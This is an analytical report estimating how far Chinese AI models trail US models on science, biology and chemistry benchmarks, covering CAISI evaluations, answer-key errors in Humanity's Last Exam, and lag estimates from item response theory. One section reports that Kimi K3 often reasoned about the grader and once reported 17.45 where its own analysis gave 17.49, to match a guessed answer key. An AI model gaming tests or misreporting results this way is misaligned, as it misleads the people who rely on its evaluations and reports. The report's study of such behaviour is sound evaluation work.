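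CAISI ran only the olympiad part. GLM-5.2 scored 74.5%, 8.5 points below Mythos Preview, 5.0 below Opus 4.8 and 4.5 below GPT-5.5. V4 Pro scored one point below GLM-5.2. Taken at face value, CAISI's standard errors put GLM-5.2 about two standard errors below Mythos Preview and about one below Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

The reported standard errors may be too small, though. Every FrontierScience score in the July report is a multiple of half a point, and the reported errors match the formula for 200 independent answers. The public olympiad set has 100 problems, so CAISI probably asked each one twice. Two answers to the same problem tend to be right or wrong together, so the true standard error for GLM-5.2 is between 3.1 and 4.4 points. If it is 4.4 points, the gap between GLM-5.2 and Mythos Preview would be only 1.5 standard errors.

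The problem writers tested drafts on OpenAI's internal models and changed or discarded the ones the models solved. Wang and colleagues expect that this made the test harder for those models than for others. If GPT-5.5 shares their weaknesses, its 4.5-point lead over GLM-5.2 understates the difference between them. Mythos Preview and GLM-5.2 come from other developers, so the filter should have affected them about equally, and the 8.5-point gap between them is probably the better estimate of how far GLM-5.2 trails US models.

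Reasoning effort can change a score by more than any of these gaps. In OpenAI's runs, GPT-5.2's score on the olympiad part rose from 67.5% to 77.1% as reasoning effort increased. Anyone comparing a Chinese model's score with a published US score therefore needs to know the effort setting used for each.

The research part would be a better test of the strongest models because their scores on it are much further from the maximum. Each task is marked out of ten points using a scheme written by experts, and a model needs seven to pass. The best models in OpenAI's runs, GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, passed only 25% of the time. Wang and colleagues ran nine models, all American, and CAISI did not run this part, so neither source has a score for a Chinese model.

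CAISI tested the April preview of V4 Pro, not the finished August version. A week after Moonshot released Kimi K3, NIST (2026) published an evaluation of the model by CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute. It measured the model's ability to attack computer networks and included no science scores.

Both science tests are public, and GPQA has been online since 2023, so any of these models may have been trained on the questions. The two held-out tests in CAISI's May report covered software engineering and abstract puzzles, not science. OpenAI kept several hundred FrontierScience problems unpublished to detect this kind of leak, and running V4 Pro or GLM-5.2 on them would show whether the public scores are inflated.

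### Humanity's Last Exam and its wrong answers

*Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) introduced a test, usually called HLE, of 2,500 expert-written questions in dozens of subjects, from mathematics to the humanities. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, a data company, made it as a successor to tests on which models already scored above 90%. Developers often quote a model's total HLE score.

FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, counted 321 text-only biology and chemistry questions in Humanity's Last Exam, about 13% of the test. It checked them in July 2025 with its own literature agent and independent experts. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that FutureHouse found published research that directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%. The remaining 20% depended on interpretation.

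The likely cause is the way the makers chose questions. They kept a question only if the leading models of the time got it wrong, and a question with a wrong official answer passes that filter automatically when the models answer it correctly. Suppose a share *e* of the submitted questions had wrong official answers, and the models could answer a share *m* of the sound ones. If the models never happened to match a wrong official answer, the share of wrong answers after filtering would be

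*e* / ( *e* + (1 − *e*)(1 − *m*) )

If 5% of the submitted answers were wrong and the models could solve 80% of the questions with correct answers, about 21% of the answers left after removing the solved questions would be wrong. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, expert reviewers were unlikely to catch these errors because they spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check the answer fully. FutureHouse released a smaller, vetted set of biology and chemistry questions.

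Scale AI revised the HLE paper in response. Its own review found that experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers in this part of the test, or 25% under a rule closer to FutureHouse's, so the two sides' estimates are closer than their headline figures. Depending on the estimate, a model that knew every correct answer would score between about 70% and 82% in biology and chemistry.

Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, checked all 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam. They work at Alibaba, which makes two of the eight models they tested. They confirmed 668 questions as they stood, corrected 1,143 and marked 689 as uncertain. One chemistry question was impossible to solve because its molecular masses were wrong, and correcting them gave a lipid mass that matched a real molecule, cardiolipin.

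Wrong answers were a particular problem in biology. Among the biology and medicine questions that failed the first check, over 92% of the question texts were sound, but 38% of the official answers were wrong. The 38% can't be compared directly with FutureHouse's 30% because it excludes questions that passed the first check.

Zhai and colleagues ran each model five times on the text-only questions, before and after the corrections. Their main results leave out one of the eight models, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-Plus.

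| Model | Developer's country | Original HLE (%) | Corrected HLE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | US | 40.4 | 48.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | US | 39.0 | 46.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | US | 33.4 | 43.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | US | 30.0 | 38.8 |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | China | 30.0 | 38.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | China | 24.9 | 36.4 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | US | 19.9 | 29.0 |

The corrections cut Gemini 3 Pro's lead over DeepSeek from 15.5 to 11.8 points, so faulty questions had made DeepSeek look further behind than it was. Gemini's lead over Qwen barely changed, from 10.4 points to 10.0. Qwen gained 8.2 points from the corrections and the US models gained 7.8 to 10.0, so there is no sign that Alibaba's researchers corrected the test in Qwen's favour.

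Qwen3-Max-Thinking and Claude Opus 4.5 have identical scores on both the original test and the subset of faulty questions, which may be a copying error. If so, the error is probably small. Elsewhere in the paper, Zhai and colleagues report a gain of 8.9 points for Qwen, which implies an original score of about 29.3%.

These totals mostly measure other subjects and can't be converted into biology or chemistry scores. Zhai and colleagues give accuracy by subject only for the corrected questions and only for a few models, in a chart. Accuracy rose more in biology and medicine than in chemistry after the corrections, so the original test probably understated models' biology ability more than their chemistry ability. The best US model leads the two Chinese models by 10 to 12 points, a much larger gap than on GPQA, partly because no model is close to the maximum score on this test. The gap may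 be larger or smaller in biology and chemistry alone.

### Tests with separate chemistry scores

*QCBench* (2025) tests models on calculation problems from seven branches of chemistry. When graders accepted numbers close to the right answer, gpt-oss-120b scored 40.1%, DeepSeek-R1 39.7%, DeepSeek-V3.1 38.9%, GPT-5-mini 37.3% and GPT-4o 23.8%. The scores within each branch suggest that each had only about 12 problems, or 84 in total, so each model's average has a standard error of around five points. The first four models are statistically tied, and GPT-4o was probably behind. The comparison does not include GPT-5, OpenAI's strongest model, so it only shows that DeepSeek matched OpenAI's smaller models in chemical calculation.

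A second grading method raised DeepSeek R1's score to 45.2% and lowered DeepSeek V3.1's to 36.1%. This changed the gap between the two models by eight points, more than the gap between most of the US and Chinese models on the test.

Test format also matters in chemistry. When OpenAI ran FrontierScience, models did better on chemistry than on physics or biology. But *ScienceArena* (2026), which tested 14 recent models on problems from 13 science competitions, found that chemistry remained one of the main obstacles, even though the top models earned medal-level scores on several exams. FrontierScience problems use only text and have a short final answer. ScienceArena's problems include figures and are graded partly on intermediate steps, and the medallists who reviewed the answers often traced failures to misread images and wrongly drawn structures. A text-only model such as DeepSeek-R1 could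 therefore score close to a US model on FrontierScience and still be far behind it on a chemistry exam with diagrams.

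## Developers' own scores against independent tests

DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai publish scores on general science tests but almost nothing on tests devoted to biology or chemistry. CAISI reproduced the GPQA Diamond results that DeepSeek and Z.ai had published, so those scores seem accurate. The choice of tests matters more, because DeepSeek's V4 Pro was about level with US models two months older on the tests DeepSeek chose to report, but level with one eight months older on CAISI's tests.

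### What the developers publish and leave out

The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, counted 35 benchmarks in Moonshot's announcement of Kimi K3. Twelve test the use of software tools, 12 vision, 8 coding, and 3 reasoning and knowledge. None tests biology, chemistry, cyberattacks or safety.

Moonshot AI's model card for Kimi K3 lists 45 benchmarks, none of them dedicated to biology or chemistry. The closest are GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam, for which Moonshot reports only overall scores across all subjects.

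K3 scores higher than Claude Opus 4.8 on 43 of the 45 benchmarks. One of the two exceptions is Humanity's Last Exam, the broadest knowledge test on the list. Moonshot AI wrote at launch that K3 still trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall.

US developers publish much more about biology and chemistry, mostly because they test for weapons risk. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine AI companies and lists the dangerous-capability tests each reported for its main model, using evidence up to 3 June 2026.

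| Developer | Model | Biology and chemistry testing it reported |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | VCT, long virology tasks, evading the screening of DNA orders, sequence design, trials by 11 experts |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | virology troubleshooting, ProtocolQA with written answers, TroubleshootingBench, protein and DNA design |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.1 Pro | LAB-Bench, VCT, open-ended questions, expert-designed attack scenarios |
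| Meta | Muse Spark | hazardous science knowledge, laboratory debugging, multi-step science tasks |
| xAI | Grok 4.1 | WMDP, VCT (text only), protocol errors, cloning |
| Z.ai | GLM-5 | safety evaluations, with no details |
| DeepSeek | V4 | none |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.5 Max | none |
| Mistral (France) | Mistral Large 3 | none |

The index doesn't cover Moonshot. An earlier Future of Life Institute table, for models from late 2025, has the same blanks for DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-Max, and again has no details for Z.ai's GLM-4.6. Meta had also given no details for Llama 4, but in 2026 it published a long account of its tests for Muse Spark. Mistral's entry is blank too, so the omission isn't limited to Chinese companies.

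A blank means that the institute found nothing public. The company may still have run tests, so a blank is poor evidence of how its models would score. Z.ai answered the institute's survey, while DeepSeek and Alibaba did not. DeepSeek has since commissioned Concordia AI's assessment of V4 Pro. US companies also have more legal reason to publish, because California requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, while China has no binding national rule on assessing such risks.

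The Chinese companies in the index publish no scores of their own for WMDP, BioLP-Bench or VCT, so only their claims about general science can be compared with independent results.

### Claims that CAISI reproduced

When CAISI checked its set-up, it got the same GPQA Diamond results as DeepSeek and Z.ai, so neither developer seems to have exaggerated its scores. CAISI also reproduced Z.ai's result for GLM-5.2 on AIME 2026, a mathematics competition. Anyone who runs the published weights with the recommended settings should get about the same scores.

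Moonshot's model card offers a second, rougher check, because it includes GPQA Diamond scores for models that CAISI also tested.

| Model | Moonshot's table (%) | CAISI (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 93.5 | not tested |
| GPT-5.5 | 93.5 | 95.5 |
| GLM-5.2 | 91.2 | 91.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.0 | 90.9 |

Moonshot's and CAISI's scores agree to within a fifth of a point for two of the three models. Moonshot's score for GPT-5.5 is two points lower than CAISI's, a difference of about four questions, which is small enough to be due to chance. Because of this difference, K3 ties GPT-5.5 on Moonshot's figures but trails it by two points on CAISI's.

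Reproducing a developer's score can also depend on using its preferred prompt. For the mathematics tests, CAISI used a prompt from Z.ai that asks for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence level. Without it, the scores were 5–10% lower. A user who types only a question may therefore get worse answers than the published score implies, and a tester who leaves out the developer's prompt can underestimate the model.

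### Tools on Humanity's Last Exam

Moonshot claims that Kimi K2 Thinking scored 44.9% on Humanity's Last Exam in November 2025. Outlook Business' *Kimi K2* reported that this beat GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the text-based version of the exam. According to Baobao Algorithm Notes' *Kimi K2-Thinking*, the model had access to tools for this score, and GPT-5 scored 41.7%.

No independent tester seems to have run K2 Thinking on the exam with the same tools, so Moonshot's own figure of 44.9% is unconfirmed. The closest independent result is on a different test, GPQA Diamond, where CAISI found K2 Thinking slightly behind GPT-5.

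The model card for K3 shows how much tools matter, because it gives each model's score on the full exam both ways.

| Model | Without tools (%) | With tools (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 53.3 | 63.0 | 9.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.8 | 57.9 | 8.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.5 | 58.0 | 13.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 43.5 | 56.0 | 12.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41.4 | 52.2 | 10.8 |

Tools add 8 to 13.5 points, more than most of the differences between the models. K3 with tools beats Fable 5 without them by 2.7 points, but trails it by 7 to 10 under equal conditions. K2 Thinking may have gained even more from tools, since Moonshot promoted it as able to work through hundreds of steps.

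A score with tools also measures something different, because a model that can search the web needs to know less and has to be better at finding and judging sources. That may be closer to how a scientist would use the model, but it makes the score a poor measure of stored biology or chemistry knowledge. Search can also turn up the exam's own questions, which are public. But a model loses the mark if it looks up the correct answer to a biology or chemistry question whose official answer contradicts the literature.

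Fable 5's scores may be slightly too low as well. Moonshot ran it "with fallback", which apparently means that a weaker model handled some requests when a safety filter was triggered. Moonshot reports that this happened on 35% of the tasks in one long coding test. If the filter was also triggered by biology and chemistry questions, the table understates Fable 5's lead over K3.

### Training on published questions

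Reproducing a score can't show whether the model was trained on the questions. Developers train models on huge collections of web text, and WMDP, GPQA and most of the other tests are online. A model that memorised an answer will give it whether CAISI or the developer runs the test.

The size of the effect depends on how hard the test is. Suppose a model would answer a share *p* of the questions correctly without having seen any of them, and it has memorised the answers to a random share *s*. Then

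score = *s* + (1 − *s*) × *p*

and memorising adds *s*(1 − *p*) to its score. If GLM-5.2 had memorised a third of GPQA Diamond, its 91.4% would correspond to about 87% without memorising. The four extra points would be as large as its measured gap to GPT-5.5. On a hard test, memorising would be far more visible. A model that could honestly solve 21% of BioLP-Bench would score 47% after memorising a third of the answers. DeepSeek-R1's actual score of 20.9% therefore makes it unlikely that it had memorised much of that test.

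Leaked questions can also inflate US models' scores, because those models train on much of the same public text. Leaks distort the gap between countries only if one side's models have memorised more of the questions, and no published result shows this for a biology or chemistry test. The nearest evidence is the Chinese models' lower scores on TroubleshootingBench, which OpenAI built from unpublished protocols.

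Developers can also raise scores without leaked test questions, by training a model on many questions in the style of a popular test. scaling01 lists this among the possible reasons for China's fast progress on one widely quoted index, which tests publicly visible skills that are easy to practise. New questions in the same style would expose memorised answers, but only a different sort of task would expose this kind of practice.

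### DeepSeek's tests and CAISI's

CAISI's evaluation of V4 Pro is the clearest test of whether a developer's choice of benchmarks makes its model look better than it is. In DeepSeek's own results, V4 Pro was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. In CAISI's tests, which cover hacking, software, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics, it was similar to GPT-5.

Two of CAISI's nine tests were held out. One is PortBench, an unpublished CAISI test of rewriting programs in another programming language. The other is the semi-private part of ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles that only a few outside parties may have seen. The table shows the tests on which V4 Pro was clearly behind Opus 4.6, along with SWE-Bench Verified, a public test of fixing software bugs.

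| Test | V4 Pro (%) | GPT-5.4 mini (%) | Opus 4.6 (%) | GPT-5.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified (public software test) | 74 | 73 | 79 | 81 |
| PortBench (held-out software test) | 44 | 41 | 60 | 78 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (held-out puzzles) | 46 | no score | 63 | 79 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 32 | 32 | 46 | 71 |

V4 Pro trailed Opus 4.6 by 5 points on SWE-Bench Verified, a public software test, and by 16 on PortBench, a held-out one. DeepSeek may have trained V4 Pro on the public problems or on many like them, but GPT-5.4 mini, a small US model, shows almost the same drop as V4 Pro, from 73% to 41%. A simpler explanation is that PortBench is harder, so the scores of strong and middling models differ more on it than on SWE-Bench Verified. CAISI's result shows that public tests can miss a large gap between models, but it doesn't prove that DeepSeek trained on the answers.

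The result applies to biology only by analogy, because neither held-out test covers science. On CAISI's two science tests, V4 Pro scored about the same as Opus 4.6, as DeepSeek claimed, but GPT-5.4 mini also scored within three points of V4 Pro on both. Because a small model came that close, these tests can't show whether V4 Pro matches Opus 4.6 in science. A harder, unpublished biology test might or might not show a gap like the one on PortBench.

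CAISI's choice of tests can reasonably be criticized. CAISI built two of the three tests on which V4 Pro did worst, and outsiders cannot inspect PortBench. Its overall estimate weights the five subjects equally, so a single hacking test counts for as much as all three mathematics tests combined, on which V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6. scaling01 objects to hand-picked weights in another index for a similar reason. CAISI also gave every model the same agent software and a fixed amount of text to work with, which might suit some models better than others. CAISI says such choices partly explain why its SWE-Bench Verified scores are lower than other testers'.

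CAISI replies that it committed to its suite in advance and didn't pick tests based on results. DeepSeek can't easily claim the same, since a company normally knows its scores before it decides which ones to publish. Committing in advance answers the charge of cherry-picking, but not the charge that the suite favoured US strengths from the start. The best evidence against that second charge is ARC-AGI-2, a test made by the independent ARC Prize Foundation, on which V4 Pro trailed Opus 4.6 by 17 points.

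CAISI's test suite also changes between reports. Its July assessment of GLM-5.2 added a second hacking test and gave no ARC-AGI-2 scores. It still included PortBench, on which GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 60.7%. Z.ai had described GLM-5.2's coding ability as between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8.

### Kimi K3 and the imagined grader

LatchBio, a biology software company, ran K3 in July 2026 on its own tests, in which a model analyses laboratory data or works on drug-development problems. In *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3*, it reports that K3 performed at about the level of Claude Opus 4.6 on nearly every test. Moonshot's selection of tests had put K3 ahead of the newer Opus 4.8 on almost all of them, so it seems to have made K3 look better than it is in biology too.

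LatchBio also searched the models' written reasoning for phrases about a grader, a reference answer or how the test was made. Such phrases appeared in about 61% of K3's runs, 28% of Claude Sonnet 5's, 10–14% of the GPT-5.6 models' and none of xAI's Grok 4.5's. K3 had 2,544 runs, so these gaps are much too large to be chance.

LatchBio checked whether the wording of the tests caused K3 to refer to evaluation by comparing two kinds of task in a biosecurity test. One kind told the model to save its answer in a file named as an evaluation answer, and the other had every mention of grading removed. K3 referred to evaluation in 26% of runs of the first kind and 29% of the second. LatchBio concluded that the habit comes from the model rather than the wording.

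The comparison does not isolate the effect of mentioning a grader, because the second kind of task also told the model to write "finished" to a file at the end. That is an odd request outside a test, and in several published extracts K3's output treats it as a sign of one.

LatchBio calls the keyword counts a lower bound, since a model can reason about grading without using the listed words. But a further count, of behaviours such as inventing data, may be too high because one of its patterns matches "synthetic sequence", an ordinary phrase in genetics. The counts may also distort the comparison with US models. LatchBio suspects that other models are just as aware of being tested but write about it less. If their developers return only summaries of the reasoning, as is common for closed models, a keyword search would miss many mentions of testing.

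LatchBio's examples suggest how a model could gain marks by guessing the expected answer, without better analysis. In one task, K3 found that one DNA motif (a short sequence pattern that certain proteins bind to) had the highest value, 17.49, but reported 17.45 to fit the answer it guessed the test's designer wanted. In another, it tried several methods to see which would reproduce a given list of 20 genes, and wrote that "the real question is matching the grader". This would not help in research, where there is no answer key.

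On LatchBio's tests, however, the runs that mentioned grading tended to score lower and used about four times as much text. So mentioning grading probably didn't inflate K3's scores there. It may not have lowered them either, because a model is likely to write more, and speculate more about the test, when a problem is hard. To separate the effect of this habit from the effect of difficulty, LatchBio would need to give K3 the same problems with and without signs of a test and compare its scores, not just how often it mentioned a grader.

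## How many months behind the Chinese models were

On the biology test that gives the clearest answer, DeepSeek's best model was probably about five months behind the US frontier in mid-2025, though the scores are consistent with a lag of three to almost nine months. Most published estimates of the lag cover general AI ability and range from three to eight months. They differ mainly in the tests combined and the definition of catching up.

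### Matching scores to release dates

If a US model scored higher than a Chinese model released, say, five months later, the Chinese model was at least five months behind. If the US model scored lower, the Chinese model was at most five months behind, provided that no stronger US model existed when that US model came out.

BioLP-Bench, which tests whether models can find planted errors in laboratory protocols, gives the clearest result. DeepSeek-R1-0528, released on 28 May 2025, scored 20.9%. The version of GPT-4o released on 20 November 2024 scored 14.9%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released on 24 February 2025, scored 30.3%. The dates for the two US models come from Epoch AI (2026), a research institute that tracks AI progress. Both models' scores differ from R1's by more than three standard errors, so chance is unlikely to explain either gap.

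The lag was at least 3.1 months, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already well ahead in February. If GPT-4o was the best US model in November 2024, the lag was less than 6.2 months. A straight line between the two US scores reaches 20.9% at the end of December 2024, five months before R1-0528 was released.

The upper limit is less well supported than the lower one because Shanghai AI Lab did not test o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, which was released on 12 September 2024. Reasoning training raised Chinese models' BioLP-Bench scores by about 10 to 14 points. If o1-preview gained that much over GPT-4o, it would have scored above R1-0528, and the lag would be at least eight and a half months.

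The WMDP biology scores are too close together to distinguish a lag of six weeks from one of ten months. R1-0528 scored 86.3%, again between GPT-4o (85.5%) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (87.1%), but both gaps are smaller than one standard error. Its score is also statistically level with those of Llama 3.1 405B, released ten months before it, and o4-mini, released six weeks before it.

Saturation usually makes a lag look short, because people tend to compare a Chinese model with the newest US models. Once US scores have stopped rising, a Chinese model that reaches the ceiling ties with the latest US model, even if that model is much better at harder work. On GPQA Diamond, for example, GLM-5.2, released on 16 June 2026, scored 91.4%, and Claude Opus 4.8, released less than three weeks earlier, scored 90.9%. GLM-5.2 therefore seems to have caught up completely on this test.

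Comparing with older US models changes the estimate. Claude Opus 4.6, released on 5 February, had scored 91% on the same test, so the lag was at least four months if the two scores are equal. GPT-5.2 had scored 92% by OpenAI's own measurement in December 2025, which raises that to six months.

GPT-5.5, released on 23 April 2026, scored 95.5%, which GLM-5.2 did not match. US developers had therefore reached that level at least 54 days before any Chinese model in CAISI's tests, but this doesn't show when a US model first reached GLM-5.2's level. Kimi K3 tied GPT-5.5 twelve weeks after GPT-5.5's release, but only on Moonshot's own figures.

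For each test, the table lists an earlier US model that scored higher. Each lag is a minimum, because an even older US model that nobody ran on the test might also have scored higher.

| Test | Chinese model | Earlier US model | Lag (months) | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioLP-Bench | R1-0528: 20.9% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: 30.3% | 3.1 | few US models tested |
| WMDP biology | R1-0528: 86.3% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: 87.1% | 3.1 | saturated |
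| WMDP chemistry | R1-0528: 78.9% | Gemini 2.5 Flash: 79.4% | 1.4 | gap of two questions |
| ProtocolQA | R1-0528: 76.9% | o1-preview: 81% | 8.5 | different testers |
| GPQA Diamond | Kimi K2 Thinking: 83.8% | GPT-5: 86.9% | 3.0 | gap of six questions |
| GPQA Diamond | GLM-5.2: 91.4% | GPT-5.2: 92% | 6.1 | different testers, saturated |
| FrontierScience, olympiad part | GLM-5.2: 74.5% | GPT-5.2: 77.1% | 6.1 | different testers |
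| World-Class Biology | Kimi K3: 47.9% | GPT-5.2 Pro: 63.2% | 7.1 | refusals |

Only the BioLP-Bench row has a large gap that one tester measured with the same settings for both models. Of the other rows, World-Class Biology is the most interesting, because top scores on this test of rare specialist knowledge are still far below the maximum. Seven months after GPT-5.2 Pro came out, the best Chinese model still scored 15 points lower. However, counting GPT-5.2 Pro's refusals as wrong answers lowers its score to about 53%, and the remaining gap is small enough to be due to chance. Different graders also marked the two models' answers.

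The other virology tests suggest a shorter lag. GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 came out eight and twelve weeks after GPT-5.5 and were statistically tied with it on questions about dangerous pathogens and routine molecular biology. But those tests have only 100 and 200 questions, so they could easily miss a few months of progress. US scores on BioLP-Bench rose by about five points a month between GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. At a similar pace, a tie with a standard error of seven points would leave the lag uncertain by almost a month and a half either way, and by more if progress was slower.

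The chemistry matches are too weak to support an estimate in months. On WMDP chemistry, DeepSeek was level with US models or six weeks behind in mid-2025. A year later, GLM-5.2 was about six months behind on GPQA Diamond and FrontierScience, which mix chemistry with physics. The difference could come from the tests, the testers or a real change in the gap.

### CAISI's model of ability and difficulty

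CAISI avoids matching one test at a time by fitting a single statistical model to all of its results. The method comes from item response theory, which exam designers use to estimate students' abilities and the difficulty of questions from the same set of answers. CAISI treats each AI model as a student and each test task as an exam question. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the probability that the model succeeds is

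*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ))

The odds that a model succeeds at a task are e^(θ − δ), where θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty, so a model whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time. The ratio of two models' odds on the same task depends only on the difference in their abilities, because the difficulty cancels out. For its May 2026 report, CAISI estimated the abilities and difficulties from the results of 35 models on 16 tests.

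CAISI reports ability on a scale where 400 points means ten times the odds:

odds ratio = 10^(difference in points / 400)

DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1260. The 460-point difference means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about 14 times V4 Pro's (10^(460/400) ≈ 14). Each score has a 95% margin of error of 28 points, so the ratio is between roughly 11 and 18. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999, which makes its odds about three times V4 Pro's.

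The same factor of 14 produces a larger gap in scores on hard tasks than on easy ones. If V4 Pro solves a task 10% of the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it 61% of the time, but if V4 Pro solves it 90% of the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it 99% of the time. A test made up of such easy tasks would therefore show a gap of only nine points, even though the models are far apart in ability.

CAISI estimates the lag in months by comparing the Chinese model with earlier US models. It found V4 Pro similar in ability to GPT-5, which came out on 7 August 2025, eight and a half months before V4 Pro's preview. CAISI describes this as a lag of about eight months and says the best US models tend to be ahead of the best Chinese ones by roughly that much. Two months later, CAISI found GLM-5.2's overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, which was six months older.

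The drop from eight months to six is weak evidence that Chinese models were catching up, because the two reports cover different developers' models and CAISI changed its set of tests in between. The lag also varies by subject. In hacking, for example, CAISI found GLM-5.2 similar to Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

Chance variation matters less here than in the test-by-test matches. If GPT-5 had about the same ability as V4 Pro, the US frontier rose 460 points in the eight and a half months from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, or about 54 points a month. V4 Pro's 28-point margin of error then equals about half a month of progress. The choice of tests, which DeepSeek and outside analysts could reasonably dispute, can change the estimate by much more.

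The statistical model also assumes that every task separates strong AI models from weak ones equally well, which isn't true of a question with a wrong answer key or one whose answer an AI model has memorised. It treats each AI model as having a single level of ability in everything from hacking to physics, so a model that is strong in one subject and weak in another gets a score somewhere between the two.

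### How much of CAISI's estimate is about science

CAISI's lag mostly reflects subjects other than biology and chemistry. The May estimate weighted its five subjects equally, so science counted for a fifth. GPQA Diamond made up at most a tenth of the total, and its 19 biology questions at most about 1%. FrontierScience also has few biology problems, so it added only a little more biology.

V4 Pro's results suggest that its lag was shorter in science than overall. The table uses the scores in CAISI's May report to compare the odds of a correct answer on whole tests.

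| Test | V4 Pro (%) | GPT-5.5 (%) | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 32 | 71 | 5.2 |
| PortBench (software) | 44 | 78 | 4.5 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (puzzles) | 46 | 79 | 4.4 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 90 | 96 | 2.2 |
| FrontierScience (science) | 74 | 79 | 1.4 |

(The two science ratios use the more exact scores that CAISI published in July.)

None of these ratios is close to 14, because a whole test mixes easy and hard tasks. If both models always solved half of a test's tasks, and on the other half V4 Pro succeeded 10% of the time and GPT-5.5 61%, they would score 55% and about 80%. That is an odds ratio of only 3.4, even though the odds ratio on every hard task is 14. So the ratios in the table should be compared with each other, not with 14.

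GPT-5.5's advantage was two to four times smaller on the science tests than on the hacking, software and puzzle tests. Saturation could explain this for GPQA Diamond, but not for FrontierScience, on which GPT-5.5 still missed a fifth of the problems. OpenAI's filtering of the FrontierScience problems may have lowered GPT-5.5's score, but even Claude Mythos Preview, the top scorer on that test, had an odds ratio of only 1.8 against V4 Pro. Chinese models were therefore probably behind by less than the pooled figure of eight months on physics and chemistry problems of this kind. Nobody has fitted CAISI's model to biology results alone, but BioLP-Bench and World-Class Biology give some reason to expect a longer lag in biology than on GPQA.

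### Estimates for open-weight models

Other organisations have measured how far open-weight models trail closed ones. This is close to a comparison between China and the US, because the leading open-weight models of early 2026 were Chinese. But it leaves out Chinese models available only as an online service, such as Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, and before 2025 the best open-weight models included Meta's.

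Epoch AI combines many tests into the Epoch Capabilities Index, which also uses item response theory. According to scaling01, the index estimates each test's difficulty and how sharply its scores respond to differences in ability, whereas CAISI estimates only difficulty. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated the average lag since January 2023 at three months, or about seven index points. In May 2026, it estimated the average lag since January 2026 at four months, or eight points.

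For each day of the period, Epoch AI takes the best open-weight model available and finds the most recent date when the best closed model was not significantly better. To judge significance, it randomly resamples its test scores many times and refits the index each time. The open-weight model counts as having caught up if it beats the closed model in at least 5% of those refits. This is a lenient rule, and requiring the open-weight model's best estimate to be higher would raise the average lag from four months to six.

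Two Chinese releases from April 2026 show how sensitive the strict rule is to small score differences. GLM-5.1 scored 149.9 on the index, just below the 150.0 of GPT-5, which was eight months old, so its strict lag was eight months. Kimi K2.6 came out two weeks later and scored 151.6, above GPT-5 but below the 153.5 of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, so its strict lag was five months. The two models' scores differ by less than two points, which is well within the uncertainty of each score, but their lags differ by three months.

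Epoch AI's figures are also closer to CAISI's than they appear from the headline numbers. Epoch AI compares the eight-point gap to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out eight and a half months apart. At that pace, eight points is about eight months of US progress. The lenient rule accounts for about half of the difference between that figure and Epoch AI's four months.

AISI's 2025 trends report gave two estimates of the gap, both based on other organisations' data. Open models were about four months behind on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which then combined eight tests of mathematics, coding, languages and reasoning. They were up to eight months behind on tests by METR, a non-profit that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete, based on how long the tasks take humans. AISI suggests the two estimates may differ because developers who are behind optimise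 more for well-known tests, or because open models struggle more with long, multi-step tasks.

AISI measured the time from a closed model's release until an open model matched it. Some closed models still had no match by the third quarter of 2025, so an average that leaves them out will be too short. AISI also found that the gap had narrowed for a year and a half until January 2025, and that how it changed after that depended on the tests used.

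| Estimate | Model that was behind | Tests | Lag (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, 2025 | best open models | Artificial Analysis index | 4 |
| AISI, 2025 | best open models | METR's long tasks | up to 8 |
| Epoch AI, to October 2025 | best open-weight models | Epoch index | 3 |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | best open-weight models | Epoch index | 4 (strict rule: 6) |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | five subjects | about 8 |
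| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | several subjects | about 6 |
| scaling01, July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Epoch index | 4.4–5.3 |
| scaling01, July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Artificial Analysis index | 1.2–1.6 |

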